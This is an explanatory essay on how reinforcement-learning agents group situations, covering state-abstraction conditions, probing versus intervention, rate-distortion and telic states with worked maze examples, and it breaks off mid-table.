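# How finely trained agents distinguish situations, and how probing can test it

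## Agents, states and internal features

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring the results of its actions with a number, called a reward, and adjusting the program so that later actions score higher. Programs trained this way play video games, steer robots and, in the case of language models, carry out tasks on a computer. Each program learns to treat some situations as different and others as the same, and its behaviour alone often doesn't reveal which. For example, a program that learns to run a maze for a reward at the exit may or may not register the colour of the walls if colour never affects its reward.

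The program might keep information about colour or discard it. Colour doesn't help it reach the exit, so training does nothing to preserve that information. But every camera image includes colour, and the reward doesn't penalise the program for passing it along. Answering the question properly requires some terms, which are easiest to learn using a maze small enough to solve by hand.

### A five-square maze

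In this example, a program moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a piece of cheese on square 4. In each run the walls are red or blue at random, and the program starts at random on one of the other four squares. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it was. The reward is 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the run, and 0 for any other step.

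The program is the agent. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, uses "agent" for anything that can perceive and act. A state is a complete description of the agent's situation. Here, that is its square and the wall colour, and there are eight states in which it still has a choice. Its actions are the two steps, and the reward is the number it receives from the maze after each one. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

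To compare policies one needs a score for the long run. The value V of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from there under a given policy, with later rewards counting for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The action-value Q is the same total for an agent that takes one particular action first and follows the policy afterwards. An asterisk marks the best possible policy, for which

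Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [reward + γ × V\*(next state)], and V\*(s) = the largest Q\*(s, a) over all actions a.

With γ = 0.9, the corridor works out like this:

| Square | Q\* of left | Q\* of right | V\* | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.81 | right |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 | right |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | left |

Every row holds for red and blue walls alike, which is the exact sense in which colour doesn't matter here.

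So far the agent has had access to the whole state, but usually it gets only an observation, meaning its sensor readings. Suppose the sensors detect the wall colour and whether an end wall stands directly to the left or right. Squares 2 and 3 then produce identical observations, so the agent needs a belief, which is the probability of each possible state given everything observed so far. When the agent first sees no end wall, the correct belief assigns probability one half to each square. If it then steps right and finds no cheese, it must have started on 2 and now be on 3. In this corridor the uncertainty doesn't affect the agent's choice, since right is the best action from both squares.

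### From observation to action

In most current agents, a neural network computes the policy. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network small enough to follow easily. The agent has twelve sight lines, each of which gives the distance to the nearest wall and a two-number code for that wall's colour, so an observation is a list of 36 numbers. This list passes through a series of layers with 64 nodes each. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) describes the general method, in which each node takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it. The resulting numbers are called activations. The network finally computes four scores and converts them into probabilities for turning left, turning right, moving forward and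 standing still. One layer also receives its own earlier output as input, so its activations can retain information about things no longer in view, as any network that tracks a belief must.

The activations of one layer are 64 numbers, which form a point in a 64-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the situation that these activations encode. Formally, Liu and Borisyuk say that a layer represents a feature if some function maps the layer's activations to that feature. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space. For example, if a wall changes from white to pink while all else stays the same, the point shifts in roughly the same direction each time. A concept is a property that a person can name and label, such as "pink wall". People use concepts to interpret features, but the two don't necessarily match.

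All the walls in their maze were white except one pink one, which stood only when a shortcut was closed, so here the colour did matter for reward. Agents trained with the shortcut mostly closed saw the pink wall often, and early in training their nodes responded to it more strongly than those of other agents. Later, the strongest responses came from agents that had seen the wall less often but had learned to take the shortcut. The measure compares each node's activity with the shortcut open and closed, so it reflects changes in the distances in view and the agent's route as well as colour. Still, in this case using the feature seems to have strengthened it more than seeing the wall often did.

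### Present, readable, used

"The agent registers colour" can mean several things. The weakest is that colour is present in the activations, meaning that someone who saw them would be less uncertain about the colour than someone who didn't. Information theory measures this as I = H(colour) − H(colour | activations), where H is the average uncertainty in bits. If red and blue are equally likely, H(colour) is one bit, and colour is present if the activations reduce that uncertainty at all. This condition is easy to meet. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a street map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, though no one uses that information to navigate.

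Irrelevant detail does seem to meet this standard in practice. *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution* (2023) measured how much information the internal representations of image-based agents contained about which distracting background the agents were seeing. The background had no bearing on the task, but several of the training methods compared left much of that information in place.

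A stronger claim is that colour is easy to read out, which usually means that comparing a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold gives the right answer. Suppose two activations are each 0 or 1, and the wall is red exactly when they differ. Together they determine the colour, but no weighted sum with a threshold can recover it. The usual test of readability is a probe, a small model trained to predict a labelled property from another network's activations. The information may still be there when simple probes fail. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that linear probes reconstructed an agent's grid map with only 39.1% accuracy, and attributes this to a non-linear code.

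A further claim is that the agent uses colour, meaning that changing the colour information in its activations would change what it does. Suppose a toy network for the corridor has two activations, w and c, where w is 1 if there is an end wall on the right and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 for red and 0 for blue. The network scores "right" as 1 − 2w + 0c and "left" as 0, and takes the higher score. It plays perfectly. Colour can be read directly from c, but setting c to any other number doesn't change any of the agent's steps. If the weight on c is changed from 0 to 3, the agent on square 5 still steps left in a blue corridor, but in a red one it walks into the end wall forever.

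Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The conditions don't require the information to be easy for an outside observer to read. That seems right, since the agent needs only its own later layers to be able to extract the information, and those layers needn't work the way a probe does.

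How accurately a probe can read information from a network's activations doesn't always match how much those activations affect the network's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision network that counts objects in simple images. It computes one list of activations for each patch of the image and one summary list, which it uses in the end to produce the count. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary list with about 90% accuracy, but replacing that list with one from an image with a different count changed the answer only in the final layers. Probes recovered the count poorly from the middle-layer lists for patches containing an object, yet swapping in one of these lists could change the answer from 1 to 2. The study tested a single counting model on synthetic images, not an agent, so it doesn't establish how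 often such mismatches occur.

*LCLA* (2026) provides the closest evidence for an agent that moves around. It studies a navigation model trained to imitate the internal vector of a teacher with direct access to the scene's geometry. Linear probes recovered the goal's relative position perfectly from the teacher's vector but hardly at all from the imitation. Yet when passed through the same action layers, the two vectors produced the same steering direction 84.3% of the time. Wheel speeds matched less well, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.60, so the imitation had kept only some of the information needed for control.

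Language researchers met the reverse problem earlier. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could reliably recover a linguistic property even from models that could not use it for their task. More recently, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analyzed a probe that tells true statements from false ones and found that the features most closely aligned with the probe are not necessarily the ones that drive the language model's answers. It concludes that only an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations, can show which features drive the answers.

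In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on a maze agent. Of the 128 grids of activations at one layer, eleven appeared to track where the cheese was. When the researchers replaced those eleven with values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the agent's most likely action at a key junction changed in 40% of cases. Values from a different maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. So the agent uses the information about the cheese's location in these activations, although the 11% suggests that they also carry a little other information.

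### Same and different

Features describe what an agent's activations carry. We can also describe the agent with a partition, which divides all states into groups whose members it treats alike. Abel calls the function that assigns each state to its group a state abstraction, and gives the example of a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. Position across the hall doesn't affect the best route, so a grid N squares wide and M long reduces to M groups, one for each distance along the hall. Ignoring wall colour in the five-square corridor can likewise reduce eight states to four.

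Granularity is how fine a partition is. One partition is finer than another if it splits the other's groups and never merges them. Grouping the corridor's states by square and colour is finer than grouping them by square alone. In many pairs of partitions, though, neither is finer. If we ignore colour, grouping the squares by best action puts 1, 2 and 3 together and 5 on its own, while grouping them by V\* puts 3 and 5 together and 1 and 2 each on their own. Grouping by V\* produces more groups, but it isn't finer because it merges 3 and 5, which have opposite best actions. Grouping by best action isn't finer either, because it merges 1 and 2, which have different values.

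*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) reports something similar in two trained networks that solved the same labyrinth. Their architectures differed only in the output layer. One network learned by estimating action-values, and its activations were alike for places that play equivalent roles in the maze, such as mirror-image junctions, where the agent may have to turn in opposite directions. The other learned by adjusting its policy directly, and its activations were alike for places with the same best action. Only 62% of the role-equivalent pairs shared a best action, and only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were role-equivalent. Neither grouping is finer than the other, since one of those figures would then be 100%. The study measured average similarity between activations, which comes in degrees, so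 it shows only that the networks tend towards these groupings.

Ranking agents on a single scale from coarse to fine therefore makes little sense. Which of these groupings a goal permits is a separate question, and it has exact answers.

### Fine-grained about the wrong things

Grouping states more finely also doesn't guarantee that the groups are relevant to the task. If the corridor's paint came in ten shades, an agent that grouped states by shade alone would have ten groups but couldn't tell which way to walk. Two groups are enough to play perfectly if they separate states by which way the agent should walk.

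Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used colour in mazes to separate failures of recognition from failures of decision. The agent had to fetch a key and open a door at the north end, centre or south end of a wall. During training, the colour of the key and door depended on where the door was, but in the test mazes both were always grey. One agent received the full image, another an image without the colours, and a third an image without the door, so it had to infer the door's position from the colour of the key. All three did almost perfectly in training. In the test, regret (the shortfall from the best attainable reward, on a scale up to 1) was 0.911 for the agent with the full image, 0.837 for the one without the door, and zero for the one without colour.

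The two failures have different causes. Hüyük and colleagues froze the part of each network that encodes the image and retrained only the part that picks actions, using the grey mazes. For the full-image agent, this recovered most of the loss, 0.647 out of 0.911. Its activations still encoded the door's position, but grey mazes produced activations so unlike the coloured ones that the old decision rule no longer worked. For the agent without the door, retraining recovered only 0.230, because its encoding lacked what the task required. The spread around these figures is wide, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact numbers. The case also differs slightly from one where colour is meaningless, because here colour revealed the door's position during training.

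These mazes also show why the agent's groupings matter in practice. Agents that look equally good in training can behave differently when conditions change, and as Lyle notes, no training set contains every input a system will meet in use. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave trained agents a choice between a red line and a green one. Many had no strong preference. The rest split about evenly between red and green, which the study traces to an arbitrary choice during training of which colour channel of the image to learn from.

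The way an agent groups situations also affects whether people can read its features at all. The value-trained network of Halvagal and colleagues has similar activations for mirror-image spots in its maze. That grouping fits the task well, but a researcher who probed the network for "left half of the maze" might find very little, and could easily conclude that the network carries no information about where the agent is.

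## Which groupings of situations a goal permits, and what finer ones cost

Some groupings make a goal impossible to pursue well, as merging squares 3 and 5 does in the five-square corridor. Merging red walls with blue ones does no harm. Merging squares 1 and 2 is harder to judge, because the two squares share a best action but differ in value. Whether that difference matters depends on what the agent has to compute.

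Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, set out five conditions for merging states, from strictest to loosest. The corridor is an MDP, or Markov decision process, which is a problem where the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

### Five conditions for merging two states

Take two states x and y, and write R(x, a) for the expected reward of action a in x. Each condition says when x and y may share a group:

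- **Dynamics-preserving:** for every action a, R(x, a) = R(y, a), and for every group G, the probability of landing in G is the same from x as from y.
- **Q-preserving for all policies:** Q^π(x, a) = Q^π(y, a) for every action a and every policy π, where Q^π is the action-value under π.
- **Q\*-preserving:** Q\*(x, a) = Q\*(y, a) for every action a.
- **a\*-preserving:** x and y share an optimal action, and V\*(x) = V\*(y).
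- **Policy-preserving:** x and y share an optimal action.

*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) introduced the loosest condition, policy irrelevance, and used it to find variables that an agent could ignore.

The five conditions only forbid certain mergers, so a partition that keeps every state separate satisfies all five. The levels differ in the coarsest partition they permit. The loosest level may permit more than one coarsest partition, because a state with two equally good actions could join the group for either action.

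A partition that meets one of these conditions also meets all the looser ones. If two states are grouped together under the dynamics condition, any action gives them the same immediate reward and the same chance of reaching each group. The same is true at every later step, so their expected rewards are equal over any number of steps. This follows only if the policy also treats the members of a group alike, a requirement that the definition in Abel's thesis omits. For example, merging the wall colours preserves the dynamics, but a policy that walks right between red walls and left between blue ones reaches the cheese from square 2 with only one of the colours.

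With that proviso, the partition is also Q\*-preserving. We can start from a policy that treats group members alike and repeatedly switch each state to its highest-valued action. States in a group have equal values, so they can all switch together, and their values are still equal under the optimal policy that results. If every action has the same Q\* in two states, the best action and its value must also match, which is the a\* condition. Dropping the equal-value requirement gives the policy-preserving condition.

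### Ten states, five partitions

A small example shows how the levels differ. The agent chooses L or R, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). Every move ends the episode except R in s2, which leads to a forced step that gives a reward of 2.

| State | R pays | L pays | V\* | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | R |
| s2 | 0, then 2 | 0 | 2 | R |
| s3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | R |
| s4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | R |
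| s5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | L |

Each of these comes with red or blue walls, so there are ten states, leaving out the forced step. The wall color has no effect. If all ten states are equally likely, the information in a partition is its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of states in each group. For example, the policy-preserving partition has groups of eight and two states, so its entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits.

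| Partition | Groups, ignoring colour | Number | Bits | Detail dropped since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state separate | none merged | 10 | 3.32 | – |
| Dynamics-preserving | s1 / s2 / s3 / s4 / s5 | 5 | 2.32 | wall colour |
| Q\*-preserving | s1, s2 / s3 / s4 / s5 | 4 | 1.92 | whether R pays now or a step later |
| a\*-preserving | s1, s2, s3 / s4 / s5 | 3 | 1.37 | what L is worth when R is better |
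| Policy-preserving | s1, s2, s3, s4 / s5 | 2 | 0.72 | how much the best action pays |

The condition on all policies gives the same four groups as the Q\* condition here, but only because the agent has no choice at the extra step. If it could refuse the reward of 2 there, Q\* would stay the same, but a policy that refused it would earn 0 from s2 and 2 from s1, so the condition on all policies would require s1 and s2 to be in separate groups.

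Only 0.72 of the 3.32 bits affect what a perfect player does. Some of the other bits, unlike wall colour, can still be relevant. An agent that predicts its next reward needs to distinguish s1 from s2. An agent that sometimes presses the wrong button would benefit from knowing that this mistake reduces its reward by 1 in s3 and by 5 in s4.

### What a probe should recover at each level

Suppose a layer's activations encode only which group a situation belongs to at one level of the table. A probe for wall colour should perform at chance at every level below the top row. A probe trained to tell s1 from s2 should succeed at the dynamics-preserving level and drop to chance at the Q\*-preserving level. The value of L in states where R is better should be readable down to the Q\*-preserving level, and V\* down to the a\*-preserving level. The best action should be readable at every level.

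Chance accuracy here is 80%, because only two of the ten states have V\* = 5 and a probe that always answers "2" is right about the other eight. The policy-preserving groups also carry a little information about value, because if the best action is L, the state must be s5 and its value must be 2. This gives the probe 0.07 of the 0.72 bits needed to identify V\*, so a faint trace of value in the activations is no evidence that the agent tracks value separately.

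Colour is also not always a safe choice of irrelevant property. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, describes a grid world whose states have two position coordinates, a colour and a counter. Besides moving, the agent can advance the counter, for a penalty of 1, or advance the colour, for a penalty of 1 plus the current colour number. The paper's method for selecting relevant variables kept colour and both coordinates at the Q\* level, because colour changes the penalty for an action that the agent should never take. At the a\* level it kept only the coordinates, and at the policy level only the horizontal one. With d possible colours and d counter values, the number of abstract states grows as d² with no grouping and as d at the Q\* level, and stays constant at the two coarser levels. Finding colour in an agent trained on this grid would be evidence against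 the two coarsest partitions, but it wouldn't show that the agent carries useless detail.

All five conditions compare the same action in both states, so they leave out a natural kind of grouping that matches an action in one state with a different action in another. For example, swapping the labels L and R in s5 makes it identical to s1. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) studies maps of this kind, which group pairs of states and actions instead of states alone. Such a map would suit the labyrinth network of Halvagal and colleagues, whose activations were similar at mirror-image junctions. To choose a button, though, the agent must still keep one bit somewhere that records which way round the labels are.

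### Where the learning guarantees fail

An agent can attach an action to each group in a partition, or it can treat the groups as the states of a smaller problem and solve that problem. Coarse partitions cause trouble mainly in the second case.

Abel builds the smaller problem by averaging. Each state s in a group gets a weight w(s), the weights in a group add up to 1, and

R(G, a) = Σ w(s) R(s, a), and P(G′ | G, a) = Σ w(s) P(G′ | s, a),

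where the sums run over the states in G and P(G′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to group G′. In a dynamics-preserving group all members have the same rewards and probabilities, so the weights make no difference. A Q\*-preserving group can produce false predictions and still give the right values. With equal weights on s1 and s2, R pays 1 on average, which is the payment in neither state, and leads to the forced step half the time. The total is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, which is correct for both.

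Totals can also be wrong at the policy-preserving level. Suppose we add a starting state s0, where R gives a reward of 1 and leads to s1, while L gives no reward and leads to s4. The true totals are 3 for R and 5 for L. The policy-preserving condition allows us to merge s1 through s4 and keep s0 separate. The planner then assigns the same value to s1 and s4, so R looks better than L by exactly 1. The agent chooses R and gets 3 instead of 5, even though every group in its partition has a correct action. The a\*-preserving partition avoids this mistake by keeping s4 separate.

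Li and colleagues proved the general result, which Walsh and colleagues state, that planning with any of the four stricter partitions yields a policy that is optimal in the original problem, while planning with a policy-preserving one may not. Walsh and colleagues also cover Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of Q for each group and action and, after every step, moves it towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate for the next group. With any of the three strictest partitions, Q-learning converges and its policy is optimal. With an a\*-preserving partition, the estimates may never converge, though the action with the highest estimate is still optimal. With a policy-preserving partition, the estimates can converge to values that are highest for a suboptimal action.

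The ten-state example shows why an a\*-preserving partition can keep estimates moving. L yields 0 in s1 and s2 but 1 in s3, so no single value for L is correct across the merged group. The estimate is an average weighted by how often the agent meets each state, and those weights can shift as its behaviour changes. If its behaviour stays fixed, so do the weights, and Q-learning converges. The weights also affect the quality of the result. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, found advantages in weighting states by how often an appropriate policy visits them in the long run, and related this to what learning from experience does.

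Abel's thesis lists a value loss of zero for policy-preserving partitions, which seems to conflict with all this. The zero makes sense if it refers to the best policy that the groups can express. If the situations in each group share an optimal action, some assignment of actions to groups is optimal, but planning on averaged groups may not find it. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which adjusts the policy directly, may still work. From s0, it could compare total rewards of 3 and 5 without estimating a value for the merged group.

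So the distinctions a goal requires can depend on how the agent learns and what the distinctions are used for. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) defines separate conditions for evaluating a given policy from data that another policy produced. In the ten-state example, the a\*-preserving partition can't show how well "always press L" would do in s3, because it averages s3's reward of 1 with the zeros from s1 and s2.

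### What extra detail costs

According to *When Do Differences Matter?*, an agent that distinguishes every possible state can learn only in very small problems, and one that groups together states requiring different behaviour can't learn the task at all.

Excess detail makes estimates noisier, which is easiest to see when the agent keeps a separate estimate for every group and action. Suppose the payments in the ten-state example had random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent made 1,000 tries spread evenly over states and actions. If it keeps all ten states separate, it learns 20 averages from 50 tries each, with a standard error of 0.14. If it ignores colour, it learns 10 averages from 100 tries each, and the standard error falls to 0.10. Coarser groups reduce the noise further but start to average over real differences. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov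 Decision Processes* states that without a bound on the loss, an agent with a coarse map can be arbitrarily worse off.

The best level therefore depends on how much data the agent has. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) proposes choosing between candidate partitions with a statistical test, so the agent moves to a finer one when the data justify it. The algorithm has a guarantee for finite amounts of data if the candidates satisfy certain assumptions.

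Finding the right partition also takes work. Walsh and colleagues point out that an agent that knows the rules of its world can compute a dynamics-preserving partition without solving the task, whereas the Q\* and a\* versions require the optimal values first. They accept this extra work because the agent can reuse the grouping in related tasks. Abel also cites Even-Dar and Mansour's proof that finding the partition with the greatest compression is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

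The argument from data applies less directly to neural networks, because they don't keep a separate entry for every group. The toy corridor network's output did not depend on its colour activation, so what it learns between red walls also applies between blue ones. Keeping colour in the activations of such a network requires almost no extra data, so the table-based argument gives little reason to expect training to remove it.

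### Groupings that are nearly right

Exact conditions are of limited use in a world where no two situations are quite alike, as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) argue in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. They study partitions that merge states when some quantity is close enough. For Q\*, the condition becomes

|Q\*(x, a) − Q\*(y, a)| ≤ ε for every action a,

and Abel's thesis gives a limit on how much value the agent can lose: 2εR_max/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest possible reward.

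In the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and a top reward of 1, that limit is 200ε. Since the agent's total reward can't exceed 1, the guarantee is useful only if ε is below 0.005. Squares 1 and 2 have Q\* values that differ by up to 0.09, so the limit allows a loss of 18 from merging them. The actual loss is zero, because the best action is the same in both. The limit goes to infinity as γ approaches 1, so it can't be applied to the ten-state example. Bounds like this show that the loss vanishes as ε goes to zero, but they're worst-case results and poor estimates of the loss from a particular merger.

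"Close enough" also does not define a partition on its own. With ε = 0.1, square 1 is close enough to square 2, and square 2 to square 3, but squares 1 and 3 differ by 0.19, so square 2 could be grouped with either, but not both. One way to fix this is to divide each Q\* by a step size d, round up, and merge states only if all the rounded numbers match. With d = 0.1, this groups squares 1 and 2 and keeps 3 and 5 separate. The loss limit has the same form, with d in place of ε.

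Abel's other approximate types compare states by the relative values of their actions. The simplest divides each Q\* by the sum of Q\* over all actions. On this measure, R's share is 1 in both s1 and s4, although R is worth 2 in one and 5 in the other. The corresponding loss limit contains an extra constant besides ε. States can also be grouped approximately at the dynamics-preserving level, usually on the condition that their rewards and their probabilities of reaching each group differ by at most ε. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) surveys methods that learn compact models of this general kind, from simple grouping to deep networks.

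### Paying for distinctions in bits

Bounds on loss show how bad a partition can be, but not how fine it should be. Information theory's standard way to pose that question is rate-distortion theory, which studies how few bits a compressed message can use for a given amount of error. *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning* (Abel et al., 2019) applies it to partitions, and Abel's thesis develops the idea further.

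Here the rate is the information that the group carries about the state. When every state belongs to exactly one group, that is just the entropy of the groups. The distortion is how much worse the agent does by acting on the group instead of the full state. The best partition minimises

rate + β × distortion,

where β sets how much performance matters relative to bits. At β = 0 only compression counts, and a single group is best. A large β favours partitions that keep whatever the agent needs to act well.

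The ten-state example can be solved by hand if distortion means lost reward. With a single group, the agent should always press R. It then loses 2 in s5, or 0.4 on average, and uses no bits. The policy-preserving partition uses 0.72 bits and loses nothing, so it is better when 0.4β exceeds 0.72, which is when β is above 1.8. No finer partition is best at any β, because the extra bits gain no reward.

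Whether a finer grouping is worthwhile also depends on how often each situation occurs, which none of the five conditions includes. If s5 came up 1% of the time, separating it would take only 0.08 bits but save only 0.02 of reward on average, so it would be worthwhile only for β above about 4. An agent with β = 3 would separate s5 if it made up a fifth of all situations and merge it if it were this rare, though the best action in s5 is the same in both cases.

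Abel and colleagues use a slightly different distortion. Their agent learns from a demonstrator, and the distortion measures how far the demonstrator's action probabilities in each state are from those the agent uses for the group. In the thesis, Abel runs the method on Four Rooms, a standard grid maze, for values of β from 0 to 20. Because this distortion depends only on the demonstrator's actions, separating states that differ only in value doesn't reduce it. A high β pushes the method towards a version of the policy-preserving partition that preserves the demonstrator's policy, even where that policy isn't optimal.

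### Telic states

All of these theories start with a complete set of states and a reward, then determine which states can be merged. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) starts with the goal instead. Long before, the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti held a similar view, that people group things together because they serve the same purpose. Different objects count as cups, for example, because people can drink from them.

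An experience is a sequence of observations and actions, h = o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ. An agent's behaviour makes some experiences more likely than others, so it gives a probability distribution over experiences. A goal g is a preference ordering over such distributions. Two distributions A and B are equivalent for the goal, written A ~ B, if each is at least as good as the other. A telic state, from the Greek *telos* (end or purpose), is the set of all distributions equivalent to a given one.

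In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) give the example of a walk to the park. Someone who only wants to get there can treat all routes as the same. If that person also wants coffee, the new goal splits the routes into those that pass a favourite café and those that don't.

Despite its name, a telic state groups policies rather than states in the sense used for the corridor. This is because the environment stays fixed, so a distribution over experiences corresponds to a way of behaving. If the goal in the corridor is to reach the cheese eventually, an agent that walks straight there and one that wanders first belong to the same telic state, even though they may group the squares quite differently in their internal representations. Telic states are therefore hard to look for with a probe, which reads activations at a single moment.

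In practice an agent can't tell apart distributions that are almost equally good. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) therefore treats two distributions as equivalent if their probabilities of achieving the desired outcome differ by at most ε. As with approximate Q\* groupings, this relation isn't transitive. With ε = 0.1, success rates of 10% and 18% are equivalent, and so are 18% and 26%, but 10% and 26% are not. The paper's worked example avoids this problem by using fixed thresholds.

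### Reaching a telic state in small steps

An agent may be able to distinguish a desirable telic state without being able to get there. Amir and colleagues measure the difficulty by how much the agent has to change its behaviour, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) log [P(h)/Q(h)],

which is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as P favours experiences that are rare under Q. The nearest point of a telic state is the distribution in it with the smallest divergence from the agent's current one. By a result called Sanov's theorem, the chance that a sample of N experiences from the current policy happens to look like a member of that telic state shrinks exponentially, at a rate of N times this smallest divergence. A distant telic state is therefore one that the agent will almost never stumble into.

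A set of telic states is telic-controllable if the agent can reach every state in it from its default policy π₀ in a finite number of policy changes, each with a divergence of at most δ. Here δ represents how much the agent can change its behaviour at once.

If some telic state S is out of reach, the algorithm adds a stepping stone:

1. Search outward from π₀ for every telic state that the agent can reach in steps of at most δ.
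2. For an unreachable S, find its nearest distribution P\*.
3. Mix P\* with the distribution under π₀, using as large a share of P\* as the limit δ allows. Call the result P_M.
4. Make a new telic state, S_M, of all distributions within ε of P_M, and rank it between the default telic state and S.
5. Repeat until nothing is out of reach.

The algorithm outputs a new goal, since a new preference ordering creates S_M. This gives the agent something intermediate to want. By contrast, an agent that learns to separate s4 from s1 gets a finer view of the world under the same goal.

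In the navigation example, an agent starts at position 0 on a line and takes 30 random steps, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ (by default, μ = 0 and σ = 1). The agent's goal is to finish between 1 and 3, the good region, and to avoid finishing between −3 and −1, the bad region. With ε = 0.1, one telic state contains the policies that favour the good region by at least 0.1 in probability, a second contains those that favour the bad region by that much, and a third contains everything in between. The change limit δ is 1 bit per step. At first the agent can reach all three states. In the reported results, moving the good region half a unit to the right puts it out of reach, and the algorithm inserts an intermediate telic state around a policy with μ = 1.37 and σ = 1.15, from which the agent can reach the good region again.

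These numbers don't fit the model as stated. After 30 steps with a mean of 1.37, the agent should finish near position 41, but the shifted region ends at 3.5. The appendix gives a different intermediate policy, with μ = 1.09 and σ = 1.24, which has the same problem. The paper's formulas also suggest that the shifted region was always reachable. A policy with μ = 0.083 and σ = 0.6 favours it by about 0.14 and differs from the default by only about 0.28 bits per step. The example illustrates the idea of a stepping stone but isn't good evidence that the algorithm was needed here.

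The proposed tradeoff is still interesting because it gives a reason for extra detail. In the rate-distortion account, each further distinction takes more bits, so the agent should make as few distinctions as it can. In the telic-state account, finer states are generally easier to reach, so an agent that can change only gradually may benefit from distinctions its original goal didn't call for.

### What the theories predict about trained networks

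The one firm prediction from the hierarchy is the minimum information each layer must keep. If information passes through a network's layers in sequence, later layers can't recover what an earlier one has discarded. A network that plays the ten-state game perfectly must therefore keep at least 0.72 bits about the state in every layer on the way to its output, and one that computes correct action-values must keep at least 1.92 bits. A layer can keep less if connections bypass it or if memory from earlier steps supplies the information, but the information must still reach the output by some route.

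A goal sets no matching maximum on how finely an agent distinguishes situations. Li and colleagues' theorems show which partitions are enough for planning or Q-learning to succeed, and the loss bounds extend this to approximate partitions. Neither gives a reason to expect training to arrive at the coarsest partition that works. A network that keeps all 3.32 bits is consistent with all these results, so probes and measures of clustering are needed to test whether real networks discard the surplus.

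Rate-distortion theory predicts that surplus detail will disappear, but only if the agent is penalized for each bit of information it uses. Some training methods include this penalty explicitly. For the others, someone would have to show that training acts as if they did. The account is also easy to fit after the fact, because a researcher free to choose β can explain many different partitions. A better test would change how common s5 is while leaving its rewards alone. If a network separates s5 equally well at 20% and at 1%, given enough examples of it in both cases, a penalty on bits probably doesn't determine its groupings.

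The work on telic states proposes that goals shape what an agent represents. Researchers could test this by changing an agent's goal and looking for changes inside the agent, but the evidence so far is about behaviour. Amir and colleagues analysed rats that sniffed an odour and then chose between two wells, which differed in how much sugary liquid they gave or how soon. They fitted a goal to each rat as a weighted sum of preferences for large amounts, short delays and the right-hand side. Compared with simulated animals that chose at random, the rats' goals put more weight on large amounts and short delays, but not on the right-hand side. Any animal that had learned which well was better would produce much the same result, however it represented the task. The method also can't show that rats have telic states, because it assumes they do when inferring their goals.

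The paper's other link to behaviour is a calculation for a choice between two levers. The policy most likely to reach a given telic state picks each lever with the frequency given by the nearest distribution in that telic state. The paper connects this to probability matching, a habit that experimenters have observed in repeated choices between two options. The resemblance is fairly loose, because probability matching usually means choosing each option in proportion to how often it is rewarded, while the frequencies in the calculation come from that nearest distribution.

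## How training shapes what an agent distinguishes

A goal sets the minimum that a network must distinguish, and how much more it distinguishes depends on training. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Each update calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the loss, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

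### Actions, values and predictions

Suppose three networks each receive the full state of the five-square corridor. One learns to output the best action, and another learns to output the value V\*. The third learns to predict what the sensors would detect after each possible step, namely the wall colour and any end wall directly to the left or right. Each network can merge states that require the same output.

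| Trained output | Coarsest grouping of squares | Colour needed | Groups | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | 1, 2, 3 / 5 | no | 2 | 0.81 |
| V\* | 1 / 2 / 3, 5 | no | 3 | 1.50 |
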